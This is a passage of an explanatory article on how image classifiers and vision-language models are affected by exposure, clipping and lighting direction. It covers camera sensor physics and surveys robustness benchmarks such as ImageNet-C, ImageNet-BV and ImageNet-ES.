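# How image classifiers behave under unusual lighting and exposure

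## How light becomes pixels and how a classifier reads them

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital picture and assigns it to one class from a fixed list, such as "teapot" or "fire engine". Nearly all classifiers today are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose numerical settings (the weights) come from training on large collections of labelled pictures. People use them to sort photographs on phones, analyse medical scans and monitor production lines. Classifiers tend to do well on pictures that resemble their training pictures and less well on others. Light is one of the most common reasons a picture looks different, as when the sun is low, a lamp has a yellow tint, or the camera lets in too much or too little light.

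People barely notice most changes in lighting. A teapot looks like the same teapot in a dim kitchen and at noon, because human vision compensates for the light. A classifier starts from a grid of numbers, and the numbers for the two pictures may have very little in common. Simple arithmetic can undo some of the differences, but others come from lost information, which no amount of training can recover. Which kind occurs depends mostly on what happened inside the camera.

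### From the scene to the sensor

A camera's sensor is a grid of photodiodes, small components that convert light into electric charge, usually one for each pixel. Exposure is the amount of light that the camera records for one picture. In the sensor standard of the European Machine Vision Association, EMVA (2021), it is the irradiance $E$ (the light power falling on each unit of sensor area) summed over the shutter time $t$:

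$$H=\int_0^{t}E(\tau)\,d\tau$$

Exposure depends on the light in the scene, the aperture (the size of the lens opening) and the shutter time. Photographers measure changes in exposure in stops, or exposure values (EV). One stop up doubles the light and one stop down halves it, so a change of EV stops multiplies the light by $2^{EV}$. The software pipeline in *Modular Neural Image Signal Processing* (2025) adjusts exposure by multiplying the unprocessed sensor values by the same factor.

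What the sensor does next is close to counting. Photons, the particles of light, arrive at a pixel, and a fraction $\eta$ of them each free one electron. The electronics turn the accumulated charge into a voltage, amplify it and convert it into a whole number. EMVA models the whole chain as linear:

$$\mu_y=K(\eta\,\mu_p+\mu_d)$$

Here $\mu_p$ is the average number of photons, $\mu_d$ is the small number of electrons that appear without light, $K$ is the overall gain, and $\mu_y$ is the average digital value. Doubling the number of photons doubles the signal above the dark level.

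The ISO setting is part of $K$. It controls how strongly the camera amplifies the signal, but adds no light. Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues explain in *Mobile Computational Photography* (2021) that a higher ISO also amplifies the noise. Phones often need a lot of gain because their sensors and lenses are small, so their unprocessed pictures are noisier.

Each of these controls changes more than brightness. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024) lists the side effects: a slower shutter blurs whatever moves, a wider aperture leaves less of the scene in focus, and a higher ISO may add noise. Two equally bright pictures can therefore differ in sharpness and noise, and an experiment that varies the camera settings tests more than exposure. Most cameras choose these settings through auto exposure, which is designed to produce pictures people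 like. Baek and colleagues point out that these are not necessarily the pictures a classifier handles best.

The linear response has an upper limit because a photodiode can hold only so much charge (its full well capacity). Light beyond that limit doesn't increase the signal. At a high ISO, less light is needed to reach the limit, since the amplified signal can reach the largest number the converter can output before the well is full. Clipping is the loss of differences between bright points once they all reach the largest value a pixel can hold. The response of real sensors often levels off gradually just before the limit. *RAWild* (2026), a paper on detecting objects in unprocessed sensor data, simulates this with a tanh curve, which approaches its limit smoothly. Bright values therefore get closer together, then become equal when the camera rounds them to whole numbers.

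The range of light a sensor can record between darkness and saturation varies with the camera. Delbracio and colleagues define dynamic range as the ratio of full well capacity to the read noise of the electronics. A camera with a large sensor and pixels about 4 microns wide can distinguish 4,096 to 16,384 tones (12 to 14 bits), while a typical phone, with pixels of 1.5 microns or less, can distinguish 1,024 (10 bits).

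### From the sensor to the file

Photographers call the sensor's unprocessed measurements RAW data. A classifier rarely receives them, because the camera's image signal processor first converts them in a series of steps whose details vary between manufacturers. The processor subtracts the value that the sensor outputs in total darkness and scales the rest to run from 0 to 1. A colour filter over each photodiode lets through only red, green or blue, so the processor then interpolates the other two colours from neighbouring pixels. As a result, two thirds of the colour values in an ordinary photograph are interpolated.

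Next, the processor applies white balance. It estimates how strongly the scene's light excites the red, green and blue channels and divides each channel by its estimate, so that white paper looks white under a yellow lamp. If the estimate is wrong, the picture keeps a tint. According to *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025), cameras typically apply white balance while the values are still linear.

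Then the tone curve bends the scale. The simplest version, which *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision* (2017) gives for the luminance of a pixel $p$, is

$$p'=A\,p^{\gamma},\qquad A>0,\quad 0<\gamma<1$$

A common approximation to the standard for computer screens sets $A=1$ and $\gamma=1/2.2$, which turns linear values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 into 0.48, 0.73 and 0.95. The curve stretches the dark end and squeezes the bright end, roughly as human brightness perception does. Many cameras apply a different curve in each region of the picture.

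Finally, the processor rounds each colour value to 8 bits, which leaves 256 levels per colour. It then compresses the image as a JPEG, which saves space mostly by storing fine detail less precisely. The three example values end up as 123, 186 and 243.

### Lost highlights and buried shadows

Too much light and too little do different kinds of damage, and the asymmetry matters for everything that a classifier can or cannot do later. Zhang, Zou and Fu (2026), in *Unified RAW Image Exposure Correction and Restoration*, put both into one formula. Let $X$ be the correctly exposed picture on the linear scale from 0 to 1, $r$ the factor by which the exposure is off, and $N$ the noise. The camera then records

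$$Y=\begin{cases} rX+N & 0<r<1\\ \min(rX,\,1) & r\ge 1\end{cases}$$

Dividing an underexposed image by $r$ restores its brightness but also amplifies the noise, giving $X+N/r$. At five stops under, or one thirty-second of the right exposure, a given amount of noise becomes 32 times as large. Some noise is unavoidable because photons arrive at random. If a pixel collects 10,000 electrons at the right exposure, the number fluctuates by about 100, or 1 per cent. Five stops down, it collects about 312 and the number fluctuates by about 18, or nearly 6 per cent.

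Rounding adds to the harm. A picture underexposed by five stops uses only the lowest thirty-second of the scale, which is 512 steps in a 14-bit RAW file but 8 in an 8-bit file with a linear scale. The tone curve reduces this loss by giving dark tones a larger share of the steps. With an exponent of 1/2.2, about 54 of the 256 steps remain. Brightening such a file spreads those steps apart, so smooth surfaces break into bands. *WildRelight* (2026) compares the two formats and reports that brightening a dark JPEG causes banding, noise and severe colour distortion, while the RAW version of the same picture recovers with little loss.

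In the bright case, dividing by $r$ does not help with pixels that hit the ceiling. Tania, Khan and Ahmad (2026) explain why in *AutoLumNet*, a paper on correcting the exposure of single pictures. A strictly increasing change of tone can be undone if nothing clips, because every output value comes from one input value. Clipping sends a whole interval of input values to a single output value, so no function can undo it. A program can still fill a white patch with plausible texture, but that is an educated guess from other pictures. The paper withdraws its authors' earlier description of such guessing as inversion. Shadows that the camera has rounded to zero can't be recovered either, so a very dark picture also has some irreversible loss. This usually affects faint detail, whereas overexposure can erase the best-lit part of the subject.

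Clipping can happen at the sensor or during conversion to an 8-bit file. Detail lost because the sensor saturated cannot be recovered, but detail lost in the conversion is still in the RAW file. Zhang and colleagues show a white flower whose stamens are almost invisible in the finished picture but visible in the 14-bit RAW data. *RawVLA* (2026), a study of robots that act on camera images, found that normalising the exposure of RAW data generally preserved more shadow and highlight structure than normalising the finished picture, and that most of the robots' control models succeeded more often as a result. An ordinary classifier receives the 8-bit file, so it cannot recover detail lost at either stage.

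The red, green and blue channels clip separately, so overexposure changes colours before it turns them white. Doubling the exposure of an orange surface with channel values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 gives 1, 1 and 0.4, which is yellow.

Delbracio and colleagues describe how HDR+, the method that Google's phones introduced for difficult light, deliberately underexposes a burst of frames so that nothing saturates. It then merges the frames to average out the noise, which is possible because noise varies between frames, whereas averaging can't restore clipped highlights.

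### Five changes that go by the name of lighting

"Lighting" and "brightness" cover several different operations on the pixels, and a classifier that copes with one may fail on another. *Evaluating Color Descriptors for Object and Scene Recognition* (van de Sande, Gevers and Snoek, 2009) sorts these operations using a simple model that applies a multiplication and an addition to each colour channel. Here $x$ is the value of a pixel before the change.

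| Change | Value after the change | Typical cause | Does standardising the picture cancel it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness offset | $x+o$ | stray light, reflections from nearby surfaces | yes |
| Gain (exposure) | $a\,x$ | stronger lamp, longer shutter time, wider aperture | yes |
| Reduced contrast | $m+c\,(x-m)$, with $0<c<1$ | haze, a flat editing style | yes |
| Colour cast | $a_R R,\; a_G G,\; a_B B$ | lamp of another colour, wrong white balance | only channel by channel |
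| New light direction | no formula in $x$ alone | the lamp or the sun has moved | no |

An offset lifts black to grey, while a gain leaves black unchanged and moves bright pixels most. Reduced contrast pulls all values toward a middle tone $m$. Multiplying out its formula gives a gain of $c$ plus an offset of $(1-c)m$. A colour cast is a gain that differs between channels. The last column of the table assumes that nothing clips.

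Standardising means subtracting the picture's own mean $\mu$ from every pixel and dividing by the picture's own standard deviation $\sigma$, the usual measure of spread. If every value $x$ becomes $ax+o$ with $a>0$, the mean becomes $a\mu+o$ and the standard deviation $a\sigma$, so that

$$\frac{(ax+o)-(a\mu+o)}{a\sigma}=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

and both the gain and the offset drop out. Doing this for each colour channel on its own removes a colour cast as well. It has a price, because the operation cannot distinguish a green tint in the light from a picture that is mostly lawn, and it removes both.

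These formulas describe linear light, but the file holds values that have been through a tone curve. If the curve is a pure power, a gain in linear light is still a gain in the file, since $(ax)^{\gamma}=a^{\gamma}x^{\gamma}$. An offset, however, no longer changes every pixel by the same amount. Stray light that adds 0.1 everywhere on the linear scale raises a dark pixel of 0.01 by 62 steps in the 8-bit file and a bright pixel of 0.8 by only 13. Image editors and some robustness tests add the same number to every pixel of a finished photograph, which therefore doesn't quite reproduce the effect of stray light in a camera.

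The fifth change is of another kind. For a matte, convex object and a single distant lamp, Belhumeur and Kriegman (1998), in *What Is the Set of Images of an Object*, write the picture as

$$x=\max(Bs,\,0)$$

Each row of the matrix $B$ gives the direction the surface faces at one pixel, scaled by how much light the surface reflects there. The vector $s$ holds the direction and strength of the lamp. A pixel's value is thus the product of the surface's reflectance, the lamp's strength and the cosine of the angle between the direction the surface faces and the direction of the lamp. Where that product would be negative, the surface faces away from the lamp and lies in shadow.

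No formula that uses only a pixel's value $x$ can predict its new value when the lamp moves, because the change also depends on the object's shape. For example, a mid-grey surface that reflects half the light and faces the lamp directly has a value of 0.5. A white surface beside it that reflects all the light but is turned 60 degrees away from the lamp also has a value of 0.5, because the cosine of 60 degrees is one half. If the lamp moves to shine straight at the white surface, the white pixel rises to 1 and the grey one falls to 0.25, even though both started at the same value.

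Shadows make it worse because they add edges that move with the lamp. An object with $m$ distinct surface directions can show up to $m(m-1)+2$ different patterns of lit and shaded pixels under a single lamp, even without counting the shadows it casts on itself. Belhumeur and Kriegman show two photographs of one face, taken with the lamp moved by less than 45 degrees, in which only a small fraction of the edges coincide. For many matte convex objects, three pictures under different lamps are enough to predict all the others, but these predictions apply only to the object in the pictures.

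*In Search of Illumination Invariants*, by Chen, Belhumeur and Jacobs, proves that no measurement of an image can ignore the lighting completely and still tell objects apart, even for matte surfaces. Given any two pictures, even of different objects, one can construct a single painted surface that produces the first under one distant lamp and the second under another. The proof writes an equation for each picture, divides one by the other to cancel the paint, and shows that the remaining equation for the shape always has a solution. Such surfaces would mostly be bizarre, so a classifier can still be right most of the time by relying on what objects usually look like. Some measurements also help more than others. From over 20 million samples in 1,280 photographs of 20 objects, Chen and colleagues found that the direction in which brightness changes across an edge is fairly stable when the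 lamp moves, even though the amount of change is not.

An experiment with textures supports the distinction between kinds of lighting change. In *Evaluating color texture descriptors under large variations of controlled lighting conditions* (2015), a classifier using features from VGG, a neural network of that period, was correct 94 per cent of the time when only the light's intensity changed and 91 per cent when only its direction changed. In the worst combinations of lights, accuracy was 85 per cent for intensity and 67 per cent for direction.

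### Three pixels, and a machine that sorts droplets

The earlier linear values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 have a mean of 0.53 and a standard deviation of 0.29, so standardising them gives −1.16, −0.12 and 1.28. Halving the exposure changes the values to 0.1, 0.25 and 0.45. It also halves the mean and standard deviation, so the standardised values stay the same, apart from noise and rounding.

Doubling the exposure instead should give values of 0.4, 1 and 1.8, but the camera records 0.4, 1 and 1. Standardised, these become −1.41, 0.71 and 0.71. The second and third pixels now have the same value, so no later processing can separate them. The first pixel did not clip, but its standardised value still shifts from −1.16 to −1.41 because clipping distorts the mean and standard deviation used for all three pixels. A blown-out window can therefore change standardised values far from the window.

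Anagnostidis, Sherlock and colleagues (2019) tested this on a small scale in *Deep learning guided image-based droplet sorting for on-demand selection and analysis*. They built a device that photographs droplets of about 150 microns as they flow past and uses a small neural network to decide whether each contains no object, one object or several. The software standardised every picture as described above. The camera normally ran at a fixed shutter time of 100 microseconds and a fixed gain. The team also classified droplets with gel beads at various shutter times and gains, and found no loss of classification performance as long as the camera stayed below saturation.

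The algebra predicts this, and Anagnostidis and colleagues also credit the normalisation. But the test was mild, because the beads were the easiest of their objects and the lamp never moved. They also did not compare against a network without the normalisation, so we cannot tell how much of the robustness came from it.

### From pixels to a class

Most classifiers for everyday photographs subtract a fixed mean from the pixel values and divide by a fixed standard deviation, both computed once from the training pictures. For the red channel of ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs on which many classifiers train, the usual constants are 0.485 and 0.229. A stored red value of 0.5 enters the network as 0.07. If a darker exposure makes it 0.25, it enters as −1.03. Fixed normalisation puts all inputs on a convenient scale, but it doesn't remove differences in exposure.

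The pixel values then pass through a stack of layers. In a convolutional network, the classic design for images, a layer slides small filters across the picture. Each filter multiplies the values in a small patch by its weights, adds them up, adds a constant called the bias, and sets the result to zero if it is negative. Early filters typically respond to edges and spots of colour, and later layers combine these into textures, parts and whole objects. In the trained droplet network, filters responded to the rims of the large gel beads, to hot spots for the small plastic spheres, and to textured spots for living cells.

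Exposure can change whether a filter detects an edge. For example, a filter might subtract the left pixel from the right one, add a bias of −0.3, and output zero if the result is negative. For pixels of 0.5 and 0.9, it computes 0.4 − 0.3 and outputs 0.1, which indicates an edge. An offset added to both pixels cancels in the subtraction. Halving the exposure gives 0.2 − 0.3, which is negative, so the output is zero. Doubling the exposure clips both pixels to 1, and the output is also zero. A filter with a lower threshold, or a network trained on darker pictures, could still detect the edge in the dark picture, but clipping removes the edge from the bright one.

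The last layer produces one raw score for each class, the logits $z_1,\dots,z_n$. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier picks the class with the largest $p_k$, and that value is its confidence. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses the same definition. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 give probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If poor light weakens the evidence and halves all three logits, the answer stays the same but the confidence drops to 0.63. Because the probabilities always add up to 1, even for an entirely white picture, the formula cannot express "none of these". The formula also doesn't guarantee that the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right.

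Confidence is still useful. When the droplet sorter accepted only droplets with a probability of at least 90 per cent, the share of wrongly accepted droplets in the cell experiments fell from 20 to 10 per cent, but it also missed about half of the cells.

A picture that is unlike a model's training data is out-of-distribution. This can happen through covariate shift, where the inputs look different but the correct labels stay the same, or through semantic shift, where the picture shows something outside the model's classes, such as a sea urchin given to a classifier of kitchenware. Unusual exposure is covariate shift, so a classifier should still label a teapot correctly if it can, whereas it should decline to label the sea urchin. Severe clipping makes this distinction less clear. The correct label for a completely white photograph of a teapot is still "teapot", but nothing in the pixels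 supports it. Baek and colleagues found that some of the pictures they took at extreme camera settings had lost essential features and were of no practical use for prediction.

A common response to covariate shift is augmentation, or training the classifier on altered copies of its pictures, such as brightened or darkened ones, that keep their original labels. To find out what a trained classifier responds to, researchers often draw an attribution map, which scores each pixel or region by its contribution to the output.

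## How much accuracy is lost when exposure changes

Researchers measure the loss of accuracy either by editing finished pictures or by changing the settings of a real camera. Editing is easy and keeps everything else about a picture the same, but it starts from a file that has already been through the tone curve and the rounding to 8 bits. Brightening or darkening that file therefore adds no new sensor noise or motion blur. Changing a camera's settings can add both, even when the experimenter doesn't want them. The two methods give quite different numbers, even for the same classifier.

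### Brightening and darkening finished pictures

The best-known edited test is ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019. It applies 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and fog, at five strengths to the pictures that ImageNet reserves for testing. Two of the 15 are plain changes of tone. The brightness test describes each pixel by hue, saturation and value, where the value $V$ is the largest of the three colour channels, and raises $V$ by a constant:

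$$V'=\min(V+c,\,1),\qquad c\in\{0.1,\,0.2,\,0.3,\,0.4,\,0.5\}$$

The contrast test uses the earlier formula for reduced contrast, with $m$ as the mean of each colour channel over the whole picture and $c$ set to 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05.

The brightness recipe differs slightly from what a camera does. Because hue and saturation stay fixed, adding $c$ to $V$ multiplies all three channels of a pixel by $(V+c)/V$, until $V$ reaches 1. At the strongest setting, a pixel with a value of 0.1 becomes six times as bright, one at 0.5 only doubles, and pure black turns grey. A longer exposure would multiply every pixel by the same factor and leave black unchanged. The recipe also preserves colours better than a camera would. The orange surface with channels of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which turned yellow when the camera's exposure doubled, becomes 1, 0.56 and 0.22 here and stays orange.

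The contrast test is harsher than it seems. At $c=0.05$, it compresses the 255 steps between black and white into about 13, so rounding removes fine differences in tone. Neither test darkens the whole picture, so a classifier could do well on both without being tested on an underexposed photograph.

Hu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Light and Shadow on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, came closer to a change of exposure. They drew 50 pictures at random from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and multiplied the stored red, green and blue values by a common factor:

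$$X_B=\mathrm{clip}\big(X\,(1+B/10)\big)$$

The step $B$ runs from −5 to 19, and the clip function sets anything above 255 to 255. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-BV, contains 24 altered versions of each picture, 1.2 million images in all. The table shows some of the results for three of the six networks tested. The stops column is a rough conversion that assumes a tone curve with an exponent of 1/2.2.

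| Step $B$ | Factor | Approximate stops | Stored values that clip | ResNet-50 | GoogLeNet | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.5 | −2.2 | none | 80.0% | 72.2% | 58.3% |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | none | 85.8% | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 1.5 | +1.3 | above 170 | 80.6% | 72.8% | 63.5% |
| 10 | 2 | +2.2 | above 127 | 71.6% | 66.5% | 48.6% |
| 15 | 2.5 | +2.9 | above 102 | 61.6% | 58.9% | 35.8% |
| 18 | 2.8 | +3.3 | above 91 | 55.8% | 54.4% | 30.2% |

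ResNet-50 lost at most 1.4 points of accuracy between steps −2 and 2, a bit more than half a stop either way. Beyond that range, brightening reduced accuracy more than darkening did. Halving the stored values lowered accuracy by 5.8 points, while doubling them, an equal change in stops, lowered it by 14.1. Clipping is the likely reason, since doubling the values in an 8-bit file makes everything above 127 equal, while halving them only merges neighbouring tones in pairs. The table also understates the loss from real underexposure, because the edits leave out the noise it produces.

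A good starting score didn't guarantee a small loss. GoogLeNet started ten points behind ResNet-50 but was within two points of it at step 18. VGG19 had the second-highest starting score of the six networks and lost 35 points.

The starting scores look suspiciously high. AlexNet, a network from 2012, usually scores about 57 per cent on ImageNet pictures it was not trained on, but it scored nearly 72 per cent here. So the sample probably came from the networks' training pictures, and the accuracy losses on new pictures could be different.

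### Newer models that answer questions

All six of those networks date from before 2020. Many newer systems are vision-language models, which take a picture and text and answer in words. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested nine such models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters and publicly available weights, on 869 multiple-choice questions about pictures from the MMBench collection. They then altered the pictures in 133 ways. Strong darkening lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on average, or about 14 questions. A mild "glass blur", which displaces pixels as frosted glass would, lowered it by 8.1 points, and strong resampling lowered it by up to 34.

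Some models differed from the average. The three Qwen3-VL models lost 4.0 points at the strongest brightness setting but only 0.2 at the two milder ones. Some mild brightness changes raised the overall average by 0.1 or 0.2 points, which Saxena and colleagues say may be noise.

Inverting every colour, as in a photographic negative, lowered accuracy by 10.1 points. Solarising, which inverts only the bright pixels, lowered it by 5.6 points even in its mild form. Automatic contrast stretching caused no loss on average. An exposure error can merge tones, but it doesn't swap light and dark, so any edge that survives still runs from dark to light in the same direction. That may be part of why these models tolerate exposure errors. Saxena and colleagues suggest another reason, though they didn't test it. Most vision-language models cut a picture into small square patches, and a change of brightness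 leaves the layout inside each patch intact, whereas blur and resampling disturb it.

The 1.6-point loss is hard to compare with ResNet-50's 30-point loss. The multiple-choice test offers a handful of answers per question, while ImageNet has 1,000 classes. The models also answered roughly 41 per cent of the questions correctly with no picture, so only about 47 points of their accuracy depended on seeing one. In addition, each benchmark's designers choose how strong a "high" setting is.

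Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, built a deliberately hard test by selecting 849 of 4,000 questions, favouring varied ones on which three small models changed their answers as the picture got worse. They tested 13 other models under 19 kinds of damage at five strengths. The average loss ranged from 4.0 points for Falcon2 to 11.5 for Qwen2.5-VL, which was also the most accurate model on undamaged pictures. These averages don't isolate the effect of exposure, because they cover blur, noise, weather and digital artefacts as well as changes of tone. They also overstate the loss an ordinary user would see, because the selection favoured fragile questions.

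In their count of changed answers, over all models and kinds of damage, 12.0 per cent of answers went from right to wrong and 4.8 per cent went from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by about 7 points. A small loss of accuracy in any of these figures can therefore hide a much larger number of changed answers, some of them lucky corrections.

### Two thousand pictures photographed again

Baek and colleagues tested how a real camera affects a classifier by using recapture, which means photographing a displayed or printed picture under controlled light and camera settings. They built a studio in a completely dark room, with a large screen, a computer-controlled camera and two ceiling lamps. They selected ten pictures from each of 200 ImageNet classes, 2,000 in total, and showed them one at a time. The computer photographed each picture with the lamps on and again with the lamps off.

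Half of the pictures formed a test set. For these, the camera went through every combination of three ISO values (250, 2,000 and 16,000), three shutter times (1/4, 1/60 and 1/1,000 of a second) and three apertures (f/5, f/9 and f/16), which makes 27 manual settings. It also took five shots under auto exposure, because the automatic choice can vary from shot to shot. The other half, the validation set, went through 64 manual settings and five automatic shots. The total is

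$$1{,}000\times2\times(27+5)+1{,}000\times2\times(64+5)=202{,}000$$

photographs, which make up the dataset ImageNet-ES. The computer paused after every change of setting, lamp or picture so that the equipment could settle. Software then cropped each photograph to the picture on the screen, and three people checked that the captures matched the originals.

The longest shutter time and largest aperture let in about 2,560 times as much light as the shortest and smallest, a difference of about 11 stops. The ISO values add another 6 stops of amplification. ImageNet-BV covers fewer than 6 stops in all. The manual photographs range from nearly black to nearly white.

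Baek and colleagues tested eleven classifiers, seven of which appear below. The originals are the image files before anyone photographed them. The manual average covers all 27 settings, with the lamps on and off.

| Classifier | Parameters (millions) | Originals | Auto exposure | Manual average | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 60 | 87.6% | 41.1% | 54.3% | 83.3% |
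| EfficientNet-B0 | 5 | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 12 | 88.3% | 62.0% | 66.2% | 86.8% |
| SwinV2-B | 88 | 92.0% | 60.1% | 65.6% | 89.0% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 632 | 94.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| DINOv2-g | 1,100 | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

The last column helps separate the loss caused by camera settings from the loss caused by photographing a screen, which degrades a picture somewhat even at a good exposure. For ResNet-50, photographing a screen accounts for at most about 6 points, the gap between the originals and the best setting. The settings, including the blur and noise that some of them cause, account for the 30-point drop from the best setting to the manual average. For DINOv2-g, a large network trained on 142 million pictures, the two gaps are 0.5 and 14.6 points.

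Baek and colleagues picked the "best" setting in hindsight from the accuracies on the test pictures themselves, which a working camera cannot do. Its score shows what was possible with these 27 settings. The manual average depends on which settings the experimenters included. With the lamps on, ResNet-50 scored 79.0 per cent in its group of best settings and 4.5 per cent in its group of worst, so an average of 50 per cent mixes settings that hardly reduced accuracy with settings that left almost nothing to recognise.

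Eight of the eleven classifiers were less accurate on pictures the camera exposed automatically than on the manual average, even though automatic exposure should be the easy case. ResNet-50 did worse by 18 points. Baek and colleagues attribute this to auto exposure being designed to suit human taste. They didn't isolate the cause, and the studio may have contributed, because a glowing screen in a dark room isn't a typical scene for a camera's light meter. The results therefore don't show that classifiers lose 54 points whenever a phone chooses its own exposure.

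The same column also shows that the score on clean pictures predicts tolerance poorly. ResNet-50 and DINOv2-g are 8 points apart on clean pictures and 52 points apart under auto exposure. Size explains only part of this difference, since EfficientNet-B0 has a fifth of ResNet-50's parameters and beats it by 19 points. EfficientNet-B0 with the best setting also scores higher than OpenCLIP-h under auto exposure, although OpenCLIP-h has about 120 times as many parameters.

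Switching the lamps affected the classifiers' accuracy most when the camera could not adjust its exposure. Accuracy changed by 2.4 to 4.4 points with auto exposure and by up to 18.2 points with a fixed manual setting. No single setting can therefore be right for every room, even when the screen shows the same picture.

### Pictures that are too light for people

Some of the settings at which the classifiers were most accurate produced washed-out pictures. Baek and colleagues show examples in which a person struggles to make out the subject, and examples from the worst settings in which the subject is easier to see. The classifiers also correctly labeled some captures whose original files they had misclassified.

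This result can be consistent with ImageNet-BV, where brightening a picture steadily lowered accuracy. The ImageNet-BV edits push bright tones past the maximum value, where they become equal, while a photograph can look pale and still keep small differences between its tones. Those differences remain in the pixel values given to a classifier, even if a person looking at a screen barely sees them. It is uncertain whether this explains the studio result, because the comparison rests on example pictures, without a test in which people and classifiers labelled the same photographs. Still, how a picture looks to a person may be a poor guide to how useful it is to a classifier.

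The studio has a larger limitation, which Baek and colleagues acknowledge. A screen is flat and makes its own light. The ceiling lamps can cast stray light over a picture of a teapot, but they can't throw a shadow behind the teapot or brighten one side of its spout, so the test doesn't cover lamps that move around a real object. In the terms of the earlier table of lighting changes, the lamps add something like a brightness offset, and the camera settings mostly change the gain.

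### Whether edited tests foretell real failures

Photographing thousands of pictures under dozens of settings is slow, so it would help if cheap edits could predict the results. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, tested this with 44 classifiers. They took the 1,000 pictures behind the ImageNet-ES test set and made 18 edited copies of each, using nine kinds of digital damage at two strengths. For a picture $i$ with the correct class $y_i$, they averaged the probability that a classifier gave to that class over all the copies:

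$$U_i=\frac{1}{18}\sum_{k=1}^{18}p_{ik}(y_i)$$

A low $U_i$ means that the classifier's prediction becomes unstable under even slight degradation of the picture. The ranking covered only pictures whose originals the classifier got right, all from the half of the collection set aside for evaluation. Wei and colleagues then checked which of these the classifier got wrong after they were recaptured from a screen or a print. The prints come from ImageNet-ES Diverse, a later companion to ImageNet-ES.

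Suppose that a classifier recognises 400 originals and that 100 of these fail after recapture. Photographing 80 pictures chosen at random, or 20 per cent, would find about 20 of the failures. If the classifier matched the average of the 44, photographing the 80 with the lowest $U_i$ would find about 67 on a screen and 45 on prints. Ranking the pictures by the classifier's confidence in the originals, which needs no edits, would find 58 and 36. Confidence alone therefore provides most of the improvement over random choice, and the edits add about 9 percentage points to the share of failures found.

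Those figures apply to mild recaptures, taken under camera conditions where the classifiers averaged at least 40 per cent accuracy. On the most extreme prints, the ranking barely beat chance, rating a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success 51 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. The classifiers misread nearly every image under such conditions, so there is little to prioritise.

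A picture's sensitivity to software edits helps predict whether the classifier will fail when a camera causes the damage, and this is not just because some classes are more fragile than others. When Wei and colleagues gave each picture the score of another picture from the same class, the chance of ranking a failure above a success fell from about 85 to 55 per cent on mild screen captures and from 80 to 58 per cent on mild prints.

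The score averages over nine kinds of damage, so it doesn't show that a brightness edit alone can predict an exposure failure. Wei and colleagues also tried 18 milder edits, consisting of geometric and tone-curve changes. With these, they identified 60 per cent of the screen failures and 37 per cent of the print failures, barely better than using the classifier's confidence alone. The two sets of edits differ in both strength and kind, so the comparison can't show which difference matters.

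Even if a test on edited images identifies which pictures will fail first, it doesn't establish how many will fail or how many points of accuracy a classifier will lose. When Wei and colleagues used edits to predict the accuracy of whole models, the benefit depended on the quantity they predicted and the method they compared it with. Baek and colleagues had already found that some training methods raise the score on ImageNet-C but lower it on ImageNet-ES. Edited images are therefore reasonable for choosing what to photograph, but they are a poor substitute for testing the classifier on real photographs.

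### Rendered objects and the direction of light

Computer graphics makes it easy to move a light around an object, which none of these tests does, because a program that renders a three-dimensional model can place the light anywhere. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) built such a set-up with 30 detailed models of vehicles and street objects and used it to test Inception-v3, a network of that time, mainly on changes in pose. The network correctly named 83 per cent of the renders in familiar upright views. When the researchers turned and shifted the objects at random, the median accuracy per object was 3.09 per cent.

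Alcorn and colleagues repeated the random poses under bright, medium and dark light. The directional lamp was six times as strong in the bright condition as in the dark one, and the diffuse background light was about three times as strong. For each object, they measured the largest difference in accuracy between any two lighting conditions, and the median was 2.29 points. They reasonably concluded that lighting doesn't change the basic finding about poses.

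The 2.29-point difference is large relative to the network's accuracy of 3 per cent, which left little room for a further drop, so it doesn't show that lighting hardly matters. The wrong answers also changed with the lighting. For the median object, only 47 per cent of the labels that were among the 50 most frequent under at least one of the three lights were among them under all three. A fair test of lighting would have started from the upright views, where accuracy was 83 per cent and had room to fall.

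The experiment also did not test the direction of light, since the lamp pointed straight down throughout. Alcorn and colleagues mention a renderer by Liu and colleagues, also from 2018, that searches for changes in a scene's lighting that make a network fail. Such a search can prove that harmful lighting exists, but not how often it occurs in ordinary scenes. The earlier texture experiment suggests that moving the lamp can reduce accuracy more than dimming it, but it used flat samples of material and an old network, so the size of the effect is unclear for everyday objects and current classifiers.

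### Proving tolerance for every brightness in a range

The tests described so far check only some brightness levels, not the ones in between. For a small network, a program can prove that no brightness level within a range changes the answer. In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) used this method on a prototype from the aircraft maker Airbus. The network sorts greyscale pictures of 32 by 32 pixels into aircraft, vehicle, person or nothing, and it classified 1,145 of 1,342 test pictures correctly.

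For each correctly classified picture $x$, they considered every picture of the form

$$x+b,\qquad -\beta\le b\le\beta$$

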